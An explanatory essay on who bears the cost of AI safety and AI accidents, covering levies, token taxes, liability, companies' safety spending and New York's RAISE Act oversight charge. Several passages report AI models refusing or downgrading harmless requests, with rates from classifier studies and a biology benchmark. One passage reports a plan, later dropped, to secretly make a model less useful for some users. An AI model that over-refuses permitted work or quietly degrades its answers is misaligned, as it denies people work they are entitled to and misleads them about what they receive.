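# Who pays for AI safety and AI accidents: levies, compute taxes and liability

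## Who pays by law and who pays in fact

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models pay to test each model for dangerous abilities, protect it against theft and run filters that block misuse. Public bodies need staff, computers and laboratories to check the companies' work. People who are injured or defrauded through AI, or who lose their livelihoods to it, may need compensation. After a large accident, that compensation could exceed any one company's assets.

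Governments assign the costs of AI safety and accidents through levies, taxes and liability rules. A levy is a charge on an industry whose proceeds go to a stated purpose, such as paying for its regulator. A tax on computing power, electricity or AI use raises money for whatever the legislature decides. A liability rule makes a company pay damages after harm occurs. The law usually puts the cost on the developer, the company that trained the model. But the developer can shift some of it to others by raising prices, paying shareholders or staff less, bargaining with chip suppliers or buying insurance. If the law makes nobody liable, or the liable company can't pay, the victims bear the cost of the harm unless taxpayers cover it.

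The legal payer is the person or company that the law requires to pay. The real payer is whoever ends up poorer once prices, wages and profits have adjusted. Economists call this the difference between "statutory incidence" and "economic incidence". The legal payer may also not be the one who sends the money to the government. With an American sales tax, for example, the customer owes the tax and the shop sends it in, but neither fact determines which of them ends up worse off.

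### What the charge is for

Whether it matters that a cost is passed on to others depends on why the government imposed it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity by putting a price on it, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to fund the public bodies that oversee AI.

A cost passed on to customers may still discourage harm. Faivre and Cen imagine a tax on the electricity that AI uses. A developer might respond by designing models that produce fewer tokens, the small pieces of text or other data in which sellers measure and bill AI use, or by switching to more efficient algorithms. It might instead raise its prices, which leads customers to use less AI, and so less electricity. Passing on the cost works when harm grows with use and customers can switch to something less harmful. It works badly when the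 harm comes from a single act that nobody can undo, such as releasing a powerful model without safeguards. In that case, Faivre and Cen prefer a charge on the act itself, as close to the developer as possible.

Passing a tax on to customers is a bigger problem when the tax is meant to redistribute money. Faivre and Cen say the people who bear AI's costs include residents near data centres who face higher utility bills, writers and artists whose work was used in training, and workers whom AI replaces. If AI companies raise prices to cover a tax meant to compensate these people, some of them will be paying for their own compensation. Faivre and Cen warn that the burden could also fall on poorer users and on small businesses that build products on a larger company's model.

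For a charge that funds oversight, steady revenue matters more than who ultimately pays. American taxpayers now bear much of the cost of oversight. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agency requested $73 million for the following year. Annual budgets shift with politics. As an alternative, Faivre and Cen point to tobacco, where fees on manufacturers help pay for their supervision by the Food and Drug Administration. But legislators can spend the revenue from a tax on anything unless the statute reserves it for oversight.

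It will also be hard for one charge to serve every purpose. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an article for the Tax Policy Center, point out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base, while a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. The outcome depends on how buyers and sellers react to the price.

### How a competitive market splits a tax

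Suppose many companies sell nearly the same AI service at $10 per million tokens, and the government taxes it at $1 per million. US legislators have proposed taxes on tokens, but these numbers are only illustrative.

Buyers and sellers split a tax the same way whichever of them the law bills. This result dates from the 1870s, and *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) opens its general theory of tax incidence with it. A tax of $1 per unit puts a $1 gap between what buyers pay in total and what sellers keep. In both cases, the market settles where the quantity buyers want at the higher price equals the quantity sellers offer at the lower one.

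What does matter is elasticity, the percentage by which the amount bought or supplied changes when the price changes by 1%. In a competitive market:

buyers' share of the tax = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

With a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of 1, the buyers' share is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. A $1 levy on sellers therefore raises the price from $10 to $10.75, and sellers keep $9.75. The market balances because the 7.5% higher price cuts purchases by 7.5%, while the 2.5% drop in what sellers receive cuts the amount they offer by three times as much, also 7.5%. If the law had billed the buyers instead, the advertised price would have dropped to $9.75 and buyers would have paid the $1 on top, for the same total of $10.75. The pass-through, which is the rise in the buyer's price for each extra dollar of cost per unit, is 75% in this example.

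The less a group can change its behaviour, the more of the tax it bears. If businesses had built AI into their work and could not easily do without it, the demand elasticity might be 0.5, and buyers would bear 86% of the tax. If data centres were also full and supply hardly responded to price, the supply elasticity might be 0.5 as well, and the same buyers would bear half. A tax can therefore fall mostly on sellers while chips are scarce, then shift to buyers once companies have had time to add or cancel capacity.

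There are few real estimates for AI. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated demand from usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Their preferred method compares day-to-day price differences between companies that host the same model and gives an elasticity just above 1. They call the estimate preliminary because sellers also set prices in response to demand, and the data cannot fully separate the two effects. The estimate also includes customers who only switched hosts. Switching would not avoid a tax on every host, so demand across the whole market is probably less elastic in the short run, and the buyers' share of the tax higher. No comparable estimate supports the supply elasticity of 3.

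### Sellers with market power

The formula assumes that no seller can influence the price, which fits only part of the AI market. Anyone may download and run an open model, and Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 companies competing to offer some of these models. But customers can use closed models only on their developers' terms. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet they accounted for less than 30% of the tokens. Customers evidently value something in closed models that benchmarks don't measure, which gives the developers of those models room to set prices.

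A monopolist, the extreme case of market power, sets the price that earns it the most profit. How it responds to a tax depends on the shape of demand, meaning how quickly customers leave as the price rises. For example, a monopolist might have a constant cost of $5 per million tokens and earn the most profit at a price of $10.

If demand is linear, meaning each extra dollar on the price loses the seller the same number of sales, the most profitable price is halfway between the seller's cost and the price at which nobody buys, which is $15 in this example. A $1 tax that raises the cost from $5 to $6 therefore raises the price from $10 to $10.50, a pass-through of 50%. If demand instead has a constant elasticity, ε, the most profitable price is a fixed multiple of cost, ε ÷ (ε − 1). At ε = 2 the multiple is 2, so the same tax raises the price from $10 to $12, a pass-through of 200%.

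These two monopolists start with the same cost, the same price and the same elasticity of 2 at that price. Before the tax, an outsider could tell them apart only by knowing how demand behaves at higher prices, so it is unsafe to say in advance that a dominant AI company will "absorb" a tax or "pass it on".

Weyl and Fabinger also conclude that a very small tax on a monopolist takes more from the monopolist and its customers together than it raises in revenue, whereas in a competitive market the losses of buyers and sellers add up to the revenue. The monopolist bears the whole tax in lost profit. It had already chosen its most profitable price, so raising the price slightly gains it nothing, because lost sales offset the extra it earns on each remaining sale. Its customers also lose the pass-through. The table applies the $1 tax to a market that sold 1,000 lots of a million tokens at $10 a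 lot. The competitive row assumes linear supply and demand.

| Market | Price after the tax | Lots sold | Buyers' loss | Sellers' loss | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, supply elasticity 3, demand elasticity 1 | $10.75 | 925 | $722 | $241 | $925 |
| Monopoly, linear demand | $10.50 | 900 | $475 | $950 | $900 |
| Monopoly, constant elasticity of 2 | $12.00 | 694 | $1,667 | $833 | $694 |

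Under competition, the losses exceed the revenue by about $38, the value of the trades that the tax prevents. Under monopoly, the losses are $1,425 against $900 of revenue with linear demand, and $2,500 against $694 with a constant demand elasticity of 2. The monopolist was already selling less than is best for society, and the tax makes it sell even less. Taxing a dominant company to punish it for its market power may therefore worsen the effects of that power.

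Most markets lie between these cases. With constant costs, linear demand and a few equal rivals who each decide how much to sell, Weyl and Fabinger's general formula gives a pass-through of 67% for two firms and 80% for four. AI is probably one of these markets. Demirer and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of use on OpenRouter at some point during 2025, and that the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months.

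Another reason not to apply the monopoly formulas directly to AI prices is that they can give implausible results. With an elasticity of 1.1, ε ÷ (ε − 1) implies that a $1 tax raises the price by $11. The measured elasticity may cover only short-run reactions, and customers have more ways to leave over time. AI companies may also not be maximising current profit. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, notes that developers pay a flat price per token, without subscription fees or volume discounts, and takes this as a sign that sellers are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term earnings. Such a company might absorb a tax for a while to keep its customers, or it might be selling so close to cost that it has no margin to absorb one.

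### A cost for one company and a cost for all

A company that bears a cost alone can pass less of it on to customers than it could if every seller were taxed, because customers can switch to rivals whose costs have not changed. In a perfectly competitive market, it could not pass on any of the cost.

The clearest measurement of how much of a cost change reaches customers comes from office supplies. In 1997 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the retail chain Staples from merging with its rival Office Depot. The companies claimed that Staples had passed on two-thirds of its cost savings to shoppers. *Identifying the Firm-Specific Cost Pass-Through Rate* (Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues, 1998) describes how the Commission's side tested this claim. They matched 30 products that both chains sold in 1995 and 1996, across about 500 Staples stores, and estimated how Staples' prices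 changed with its own costs when Office Depot's costs stayed the same. When Staples' costs alone fell by 10%, its prices fell by about 1.5%. When both chains' costs fell by 10%, its prices fell by about 8.5%. Leaving Office Depot's costs out of the calculation gave a price fall of 5.7%, which blended the two effects and would have misled the court.

The companies objected that 17 of the 30 products were pens, which made up only 2.3% of Staples' sales. The economists then repeated the estimate on products that the companies' own expert had matched, and the results barely changed. The judge relied on the 15% figure. Office supplies are very different from AI. These figures are also percentage responses, which differ from cents on the dollar whenever price and cost differ, but that difference is too small to explain the gap between 15% and 85%.

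RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the British competition authority of the time, found the same pattern in most economic models and some support for it in the data, but no clear evidence of how large the difference usually is. By this rule, an AI company that adds expensive safeguards when its rivals do not will probably pay for them largely out of its own profits. If a law requires the same safeguards of every seller, customers will pay for most of them. Laws that cover only frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general models, fall in between, because these companies' customers can switch to a model below the legal threshold, but only if it is good enough for the job.

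A cost may also fall further up the supply chain, on the chip maker or the data centre, and then pass through several businesses before it reaches a user. RBB Economics shows that the pass-on rates multiply. If a cloud company, an AI developer and a deployer (a business that uses someone else's model in its own product) each pass on 80% of a cost increase, the final customer pays 51 cents for each dollar of the original increase. If each passes on 120%, the customer pays $1.73.

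### Costs per unit and fixed costs

A company sets its price by comparing what one more sale brings in with what it costs. A tax on tokens changes that comparison, unlike a fixed cost, which is the same however much the company sells. If a regulator charges the monopolist in the earlier example a flat fee, or a court orders it to pay for something it did three years ago, its best price is still $10. Charging more would only reduce its profit further, so the shareholders pay.

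Gordon and Patel apply the same logic to taxes on AI. A tax on each use of a model falls on every user, and since businesses use AI to produce other goods and services, its cost can spread through the economy. A tax on a true windfall profit would not discourage use or reduce the investment behind the profit. They also say that such windfalls are hard to tax under the existing system, and that any real revenue may be years away.

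Some safety costs are fixed, and others grow with use. Testing a model before release costs the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million go on to use it, but the cost of running a misuse filter on each request rises with the number of requests. A flat registration fee is also fixed, while a levy set as a share of revenue grows with each sale, much like a token tax.

The rule has limits. A company that cannot cover its fixed costs will eventually close, or never open, and the remaining companies, facing less competition, can charge more. Investors may also expect a supposedly one-off payment to be followed by others. RBB Economics, whose review focuses on the cost of each extra unit, accepts that companies sometimes pass on fixed costs and advises checking the evidence in each case. For large technology companies, the closest evidence comes from digital services taxes, which several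 governments charge on the revenue of online platforms.

### Damages as a tax, and companies that cannot pay

Liability can affect prices as a tax does, even though money changes hands only after someone suffers harm, because a company that expects to pay damages can work out an average cost per sale. If one lot of tokens in every million leads to harm worth $1 million, and the company must always compensate the victim in full, its expected damages are $1 per lot. This affects its pricing in the same way as the $1 tax, and the customer may end up paying 75 cents of it. Unlike the tax, expected damages fall if the company makes its product safer.

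That reasoning assumes that the company can pay. Economists call a company judgment-proof when the damages it owes exceed its assets and insurance. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects a party that can make an accident less likely by taking care. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability exactly like one that causes $30,000, because they lose everything either way. The paper also considers an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may spend too little on its safety.

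The same arithmetic gives very large gaps for AI. If a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so it expects to pay 0.1% of that, or $10 million, and has reason to include only that amount in its prices. The other $990 million of expected harm falls on the potential victims, or on taxpayers if the government helps them. A developer worth $500 billion would expect to pay $500 million, half the expected harm.

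The choice of liability rule affects how much care such a company takes. Under strict liability, a company must compensate people harmed by its defective product even if it was not careless. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the $10 billion developer could halve the chance of disaster by spending $8 million, which would remove $500 million of expected harm to society. Under strict liability, the developer would decline because it would save only $5 million in expected damages. Under a negligence rule that required the precaution, it would spend the $8 million to avoid all $10 million of its expected damages. For this reason, Shavell finds the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence. But a negligence rule leaves the victims of a careful company without compensation, and if the precaution cost $12 million, the developer would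 refuse it under either rule.

Insurance could in principle fill the gap, but the companies that most need it have the least reason to buy it. If Shavell's party with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. For the $10 billion developer, the proportion is 99%. Full cover at a fair price would cost it $1 billion, while its expected loss without insurance is $10 million. A wealthier rival that did insure would also find it hard to recover the premium from its customers, because the uninsured company would not have that cost. Staples was in the same position and could not escape it by raising prices.

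Governments can respond by requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance before they engage in a risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that either requirement can shut out companies with few assets whose work would have been worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful when the insurer can observe how much care they take, and less careful when it cannot, since the insurer then pays for accidents without rewarding precautions. Insurers are poorly placed to observe this in AI for now, because methods for auditing and measuring AI systems are still at an early stage, as Faivre and Cen acknowledge. A tax avoids the problem of companies being unable to pay for the harm they cause, because the government collects it before any accident. However, the government must then estimate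 the expected harm, and for catastrophic risks Faivre and Cen consider both the probability and the size of the harm inherently speculative.

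## Safety work that AI companies fund themselves

AI companies fund safety work voluntarily, but they rarely publish how much they spend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discloses more than most. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a public share offering. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives the company's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year as $8.95 billion. That sum covers training new models and running Claude for customers, and the newspaper's breakdown has no separate figure for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he gave no number. OpenAI was more specific in July 2023, when it promised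 a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Google DeepMind does not appear to publish a safety budget.

The costs of this work have to be pieced together from scattered figures. They include staff, testing, computing power for filters, harmless requests that the filters block or send to a weaker model, and delays to new models. Different people pay for each of these.

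### Staff and testing

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. The company had about 5,300 staff in September, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so this was roughly 3% of its workforce. If each engineer costs $1 million a year in pay and shares, which is only a guess, the move costs $150 million a year, plus the value of the products they would otherwise have built. Testing adds to the cost. Before releasing the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran its own safety evaluations and had both staff and outsiders try to make the model misbehave, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

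These costs are mostly fixed, so raising prices to cover them would not increase profit in the short run, and shareholders bear them instead. Anthropic's shareholders have little power to object. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders also control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Investors who understood this presumably paid a little less for their shares. If so, the earlier owners bore some of the future cost of safety, because they gave up a larger part of the company for the same money.

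### Computing power for filters

Anthropic uses classifiers to screen requests to its most capable models. These smaller AI systems read a conversation and block harmful answers, such as those that could help someone make a chemical weapon. The classifiers use computing power on each request, so their cost grows with use. Anthropic's researchers reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests. For the monopolist described earlier, whose cost was $5 per million tokens, the same percentage increase would add $1.19, more than the $1 tax in that example.

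Later versions cost much less to run. The design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) first screens exchanges using signals that the main model already produces as it answers, which takes very little extra computation. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more. The researchers put the computing cost at one-fortieth that of their baseline, a single classifier that processes every exchange in full.

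The total cost of screening depends on how much of Anthropic's computing serves customers. If half of the $8.95 billion had gone to serving customers, and every request had passed through filters as expensive as those of 2025, screening would have cost about $860 million in six months. The newer design would have cost a small fraction of that, too little to affect prices much.

### Refused requests and weaker answers

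Filters also refuse some legitimate requests from users. The first classifiers raised the share of live requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests. The latest version refused 0.05% of live traffic, or one request in 2,000, during its first week in use. Both figures include justified refusals, so the latest version's wrongful refusal rate is below 0.05%.

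Averages like these don't show how much error rates differ between users. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In Anthropic's tests, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. A company can therefore spend more on computing to reduce wrong refusals for chemists, or save the money and leave them with more refusals.

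Measurements from outside Anthropic support this. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models screened biological sequences, some from toxins and others harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Opus 4.8 with 6.6% and Haiku 4.5 with none. Sonnet refused 83% of the toxins, Opus 76% and Haiku none. Sonnet therefore gave nearly six times as many needless refusals as Opus, with little or no extra caution about toxins. These rates don't measure how often the models refuse ordinary requests, because the test covered only a subject on which Anthropic is especially cautious.

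This drawback was easier to see with Claude Fable 5. Its safeguards passed risky requests to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. The topics included cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but would be triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is far above the 0.05% for the classifiers, although it counts whole sessions instead of single requests and covers more topics. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

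When a safety filter sends a session to an older model, a subscriber on a flat monthly plan pays the same price for a weaker answer. Economists would call this a rise in the quality-adjusted price. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and gets half the usual value from sessions that the older model handles. If that happens in 5% of sessions, the subscriber loses $5 of value a month. A biologist who sees it in 40% of sessions loses $40. The filter concentrates the cost of safety on people with legitimate work in dangerous subjects, whereas a token tax would spread it across all users in proportion to their use.

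Customers can also find it hard to tell when safety measures reduce a model's quality. Anthropic at first planned to make Fable 5 less useful for building rival AI models without telling the user, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reports that after criticism, Anthropic dropped the secrecy and openly sent those requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several professional testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. A buyer comparing models by price and benchmark score would then have had little idea of the quality they were getting.

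### Delayed models

A developer that holds a model back loses sales and possibly its lead over rivals. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's later estimate that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In August, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model it had no plans to release, while OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

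On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company would use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards improved.

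Amodei called the postponed launches "costly" but gave no figure. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic gets more than 80% of its quarterly revenue from models less than six months old. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months and rivals do not wait, a six-week delay in its release would take up nearly a quarter of its best-selling period, though a six-week delay in training may postpone the release by less. Anthropic must also pay for most of its computing capacity even if it goes unused. Its cloud suppliers therefore lose little from a delay, while Anthropic has to find other work for the chips, such as serving customers or running smaller experiments.

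Anthropic's share price is no help in estimating the cost of the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a major stock index. Tech Trenches also pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when it would otherwise have started training.

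The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thought this slightly too low in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Research that makes later models more capable continues during the delay, so the company can make up much of the lost time. The group expected a longer postponement from another measure that Amodei announced, a wait of 14 days before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. If this continued throughout the period of rapid AI progress that the group expects, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Neither forecast measures the value of better security against theft, which is part of what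 Anthropic says it is paying for.

### Can one company recover the cost?

Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without them, according to Yeni Şafak. A cost that rivals don't share is hard to pass on to customers, as with Staples, whose customers could go to Office Depot. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, and many of them can use less if prices rise. Yeni Şafak also reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, and the Chinese company Moonshot sold a competing model at half the price of Opus 5.5. These falling prices leave little room for a surcharge, though they don't prove that shareholders absorbed the cost of safety, because the cost of running models was probably falling too.

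A company can also lose customers by enforcing safety rules. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion in revenue, more than any other safety-related sum Anthropic is known to have published. Not all of this is a cost of safety, because some customers broke commercial rules and blocking any of them frees computing power for others. Anthropic also refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic has warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases.

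But safety may also help to sell the product. Business customers have reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to leak their data, damage their systems or embarrass them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers, until other companies copy them. Stratechery is more sceptical of Anthropic's motives but also says the company's safety policies tend to be good for its business. Figures from the developer platform Vercel fit this view. In August, open models handled more than half of its text traffic, but Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending, Yeni Şafak reports, so many customers evidently pay far more for Claude than they would for a free alternative.

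They may be paying for better answers, however, and the Vercel figures cannot separate quality from safety. One of Fable 5's safeguards gives some idea of how business customers react to inconvenient safety measures. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their data for 30 days, including businesses whose contracts had promised that it would keep none. Some professional testers responded by withholding their private test questions. Mowshowitz lists the rule, along with unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI, among the causes of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, so the rule's own effect is unclear.

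The argument is also weaker for some kinds of safety, because the market probably rewards a company much less for protecting the public than for protecting its customers. A bank gains directly if the model it uses doesn't expose its accounts. If the same model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, the bank gains almost nothing extra, because everyone shares that benefit, including customers of less careful companies.

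### Slowing down together

Companies could avoid losing business to less careful rivals if they all accepted the same limits. Amodei proposed this on September 12, 2026, arguing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed his call for a slowdown, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).

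US antitrust law lets a company slow down by itself, but it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, claiming that public statements by the companies' leaders in favour of a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Statements of support are not necessarily an agreement, and Amodei's request suggests that he thought companies were not yet free to agree on a slowdown. But successful plaintiffs in US antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, so even a weak claim may discourage companies from discussing common limits. The complaint also concerns who pays for an agreed slowdown, since subscribers could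 go on paying the same fee for a product that improved more slowly, with no faster rival to switch to.

A law could impose the same limits on every developer without an agreement between companies. Amodei has proposed a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that if such a rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. American companies would not lose ground to each other by obeying the rule, but a US law would not bind developers in China, including those that give their models away.

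## New York's charge on frontier developers to fund safety oversight

Starting January 1, 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require the largest AI companies to share the small cost of the public office that supervises them.

The law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes the Act's two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies, so Google's advertising sales alone would put it over the threshold. Large frontier developers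 must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models.

Only the large developers pay for the oversight. Section 1428 of the amended Act, published by the New York State Senate, requires the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to charge them "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the Act. The supervising office must also handle incident reports from smaller frontier developers and the public, so the large developers will pay part of the cost of supervising their smaller competitors.

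### How much the state needs to collect

The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Governor Kathy Hochul asked for $21.2 million to run it in the fiscal year that ends in March 2027, and the legislature gave it $10.4 million, according to the New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report*. Hochul announced its first full-time hire on September 21 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that more full-time staff were due to join in the following weeks and months.

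The amount charged to developers may differ from DIGIT's budget. The New York Governor's Office's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium* describes an office responsible for digital safety in general, which will deal with frontier developers first. The department can charge developers only for the RAISE Act work, including a share of overheads such as rent and computers, so someone will have to decide how much of each employee's time counts as RAISE Act work.

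Lawyers may also disagree about which work the charge covers. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes it as a charge for the cost of administering the disclosure obligations. The statute's wording is wider and includes all the Act's obligations, such as incident reporting. Neither version clearly covers the state Attorney General's new enforcement unit, which was announced on November 17 and will pursue violations. Unless the department finds a way to include that unit, New York taxpayers will probably pay for it.

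The published guidance gives companies little help in estimating their bills. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened on November 10 and that large developers must pay assessments. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, tells developers to put the payments in their calendars. Neither gives a formula for calculating them. The Act requires DIGIT to publish a list of registered companies, which will in effect be the list of payers, but companies have until January 1 to register.

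The penalties for not paying are mild. After a hearing, DIGIT may demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed". A company that refuses to pay would owe double if this is added to the original debt, but nothing extra if it replaces the debt. Failing to file the disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which may be less than the company's share of the assessments, but DIGIT can also claim that share from a company that stays unregistered. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act also bars unregistered large developers from operating frontier models in New York, and for most of them access to that market is worth far more than any of the fines.

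### In proportion to what?

"Pro rata" means "in proportion", but the Act doesn't specify in proportion to what. Suppose the department has to collect $20 million from three firms. Firm A sells $60 billion of AI services a year and loses $5 billion. Firm B sells $30 billion and loses $1 billion. Firm C sells $10 billion, but it belongs to a group whose other businesses bring the group's total profit to $20 billion.

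| Sharing rule | Firm A pays | Firm B pays | Firm C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $6.7 million | $6.7 million | $6.7 million |
| AI revenue | $12 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| Group profit | $0 | $0 | $20 million |

Firm C pays ten times as much under the profit rule as under the revenue rule for the same supervision. Firm A pays either the most of any firm or nothing, depending on the rule.

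Whether the department counts group revenue or only AI revenue matters almost as much. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in more than $400 billion in 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was equivalent to about $44 billion a year. If the department used group revenue, Alphabet would pay about nine times as much as Anthropic, largely because of its advertising business. If it counted only AI sales, Anthropic might well pay more than Google.

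Equal shares are the easiest to calculate and need no financial data, but they are hard on a company that has only just crossed the threshold. If a fourth firm with revenue just over $500 million joined the three above, an equal share would cost it $5 million, or 1% of its revenue, while the same $5 million would be less than 0.01% of Firm A's revenue. Under the revenue rule, the newcomer would pay about $100,000. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used something close to equal shares, charging each large operating reactor the same annual fee of a little over $5 million, whatever its output. When reactors closed, the remaining ones had to cover more of the commission's fixed costs, and in 2018 Congress limited the fee. AI has fewer payers than nuclear power has reactors, so one merger or withdrawal from New York could noticeably raise everyone else's share.

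The department could also charge each company for the hours it spends on it, as the nuclear regulator does for reviewing licence applications. That seems fair, since companies that need more supervision would pay more, but it would suit the RAISE Act poorly. The Act relies on companies to report their own incidents, and each report would add to the company's bill.

The department's existing rules are a better guide to what it may choose. It charges insurers in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state. For banks, the law lets it set any proportions it considers just and reasonable. Its newest scheme covers virtual currency firms. According to CryptoSlate's *New York NYDFS Virtual Currency Assessment Regulation*, the department bills these firms quarterly based on estimates, makes a correction at the end of the year, and sets each firm's share partly by how much currency it holds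 for customers and how many transactions it handles. All of these measure the size of the supervised business. For AI, the nearest equivalents would be sales to customers in New York or the number of tokens processed for them. Under a token count, a developer that gives its models away for others to run would pay very little, even though the state can't ask it to withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

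### What happened when the European Union tried this

The European Union has already had to choose a rule for dividing a very similar charge among companies. Under its Digital Services Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and recovers the cost through an annual fee. It estimates its costs, then divides them among the companies in proportion to their services' users. But no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. Any part of a company's share above that limit moves to companies still below theirs.

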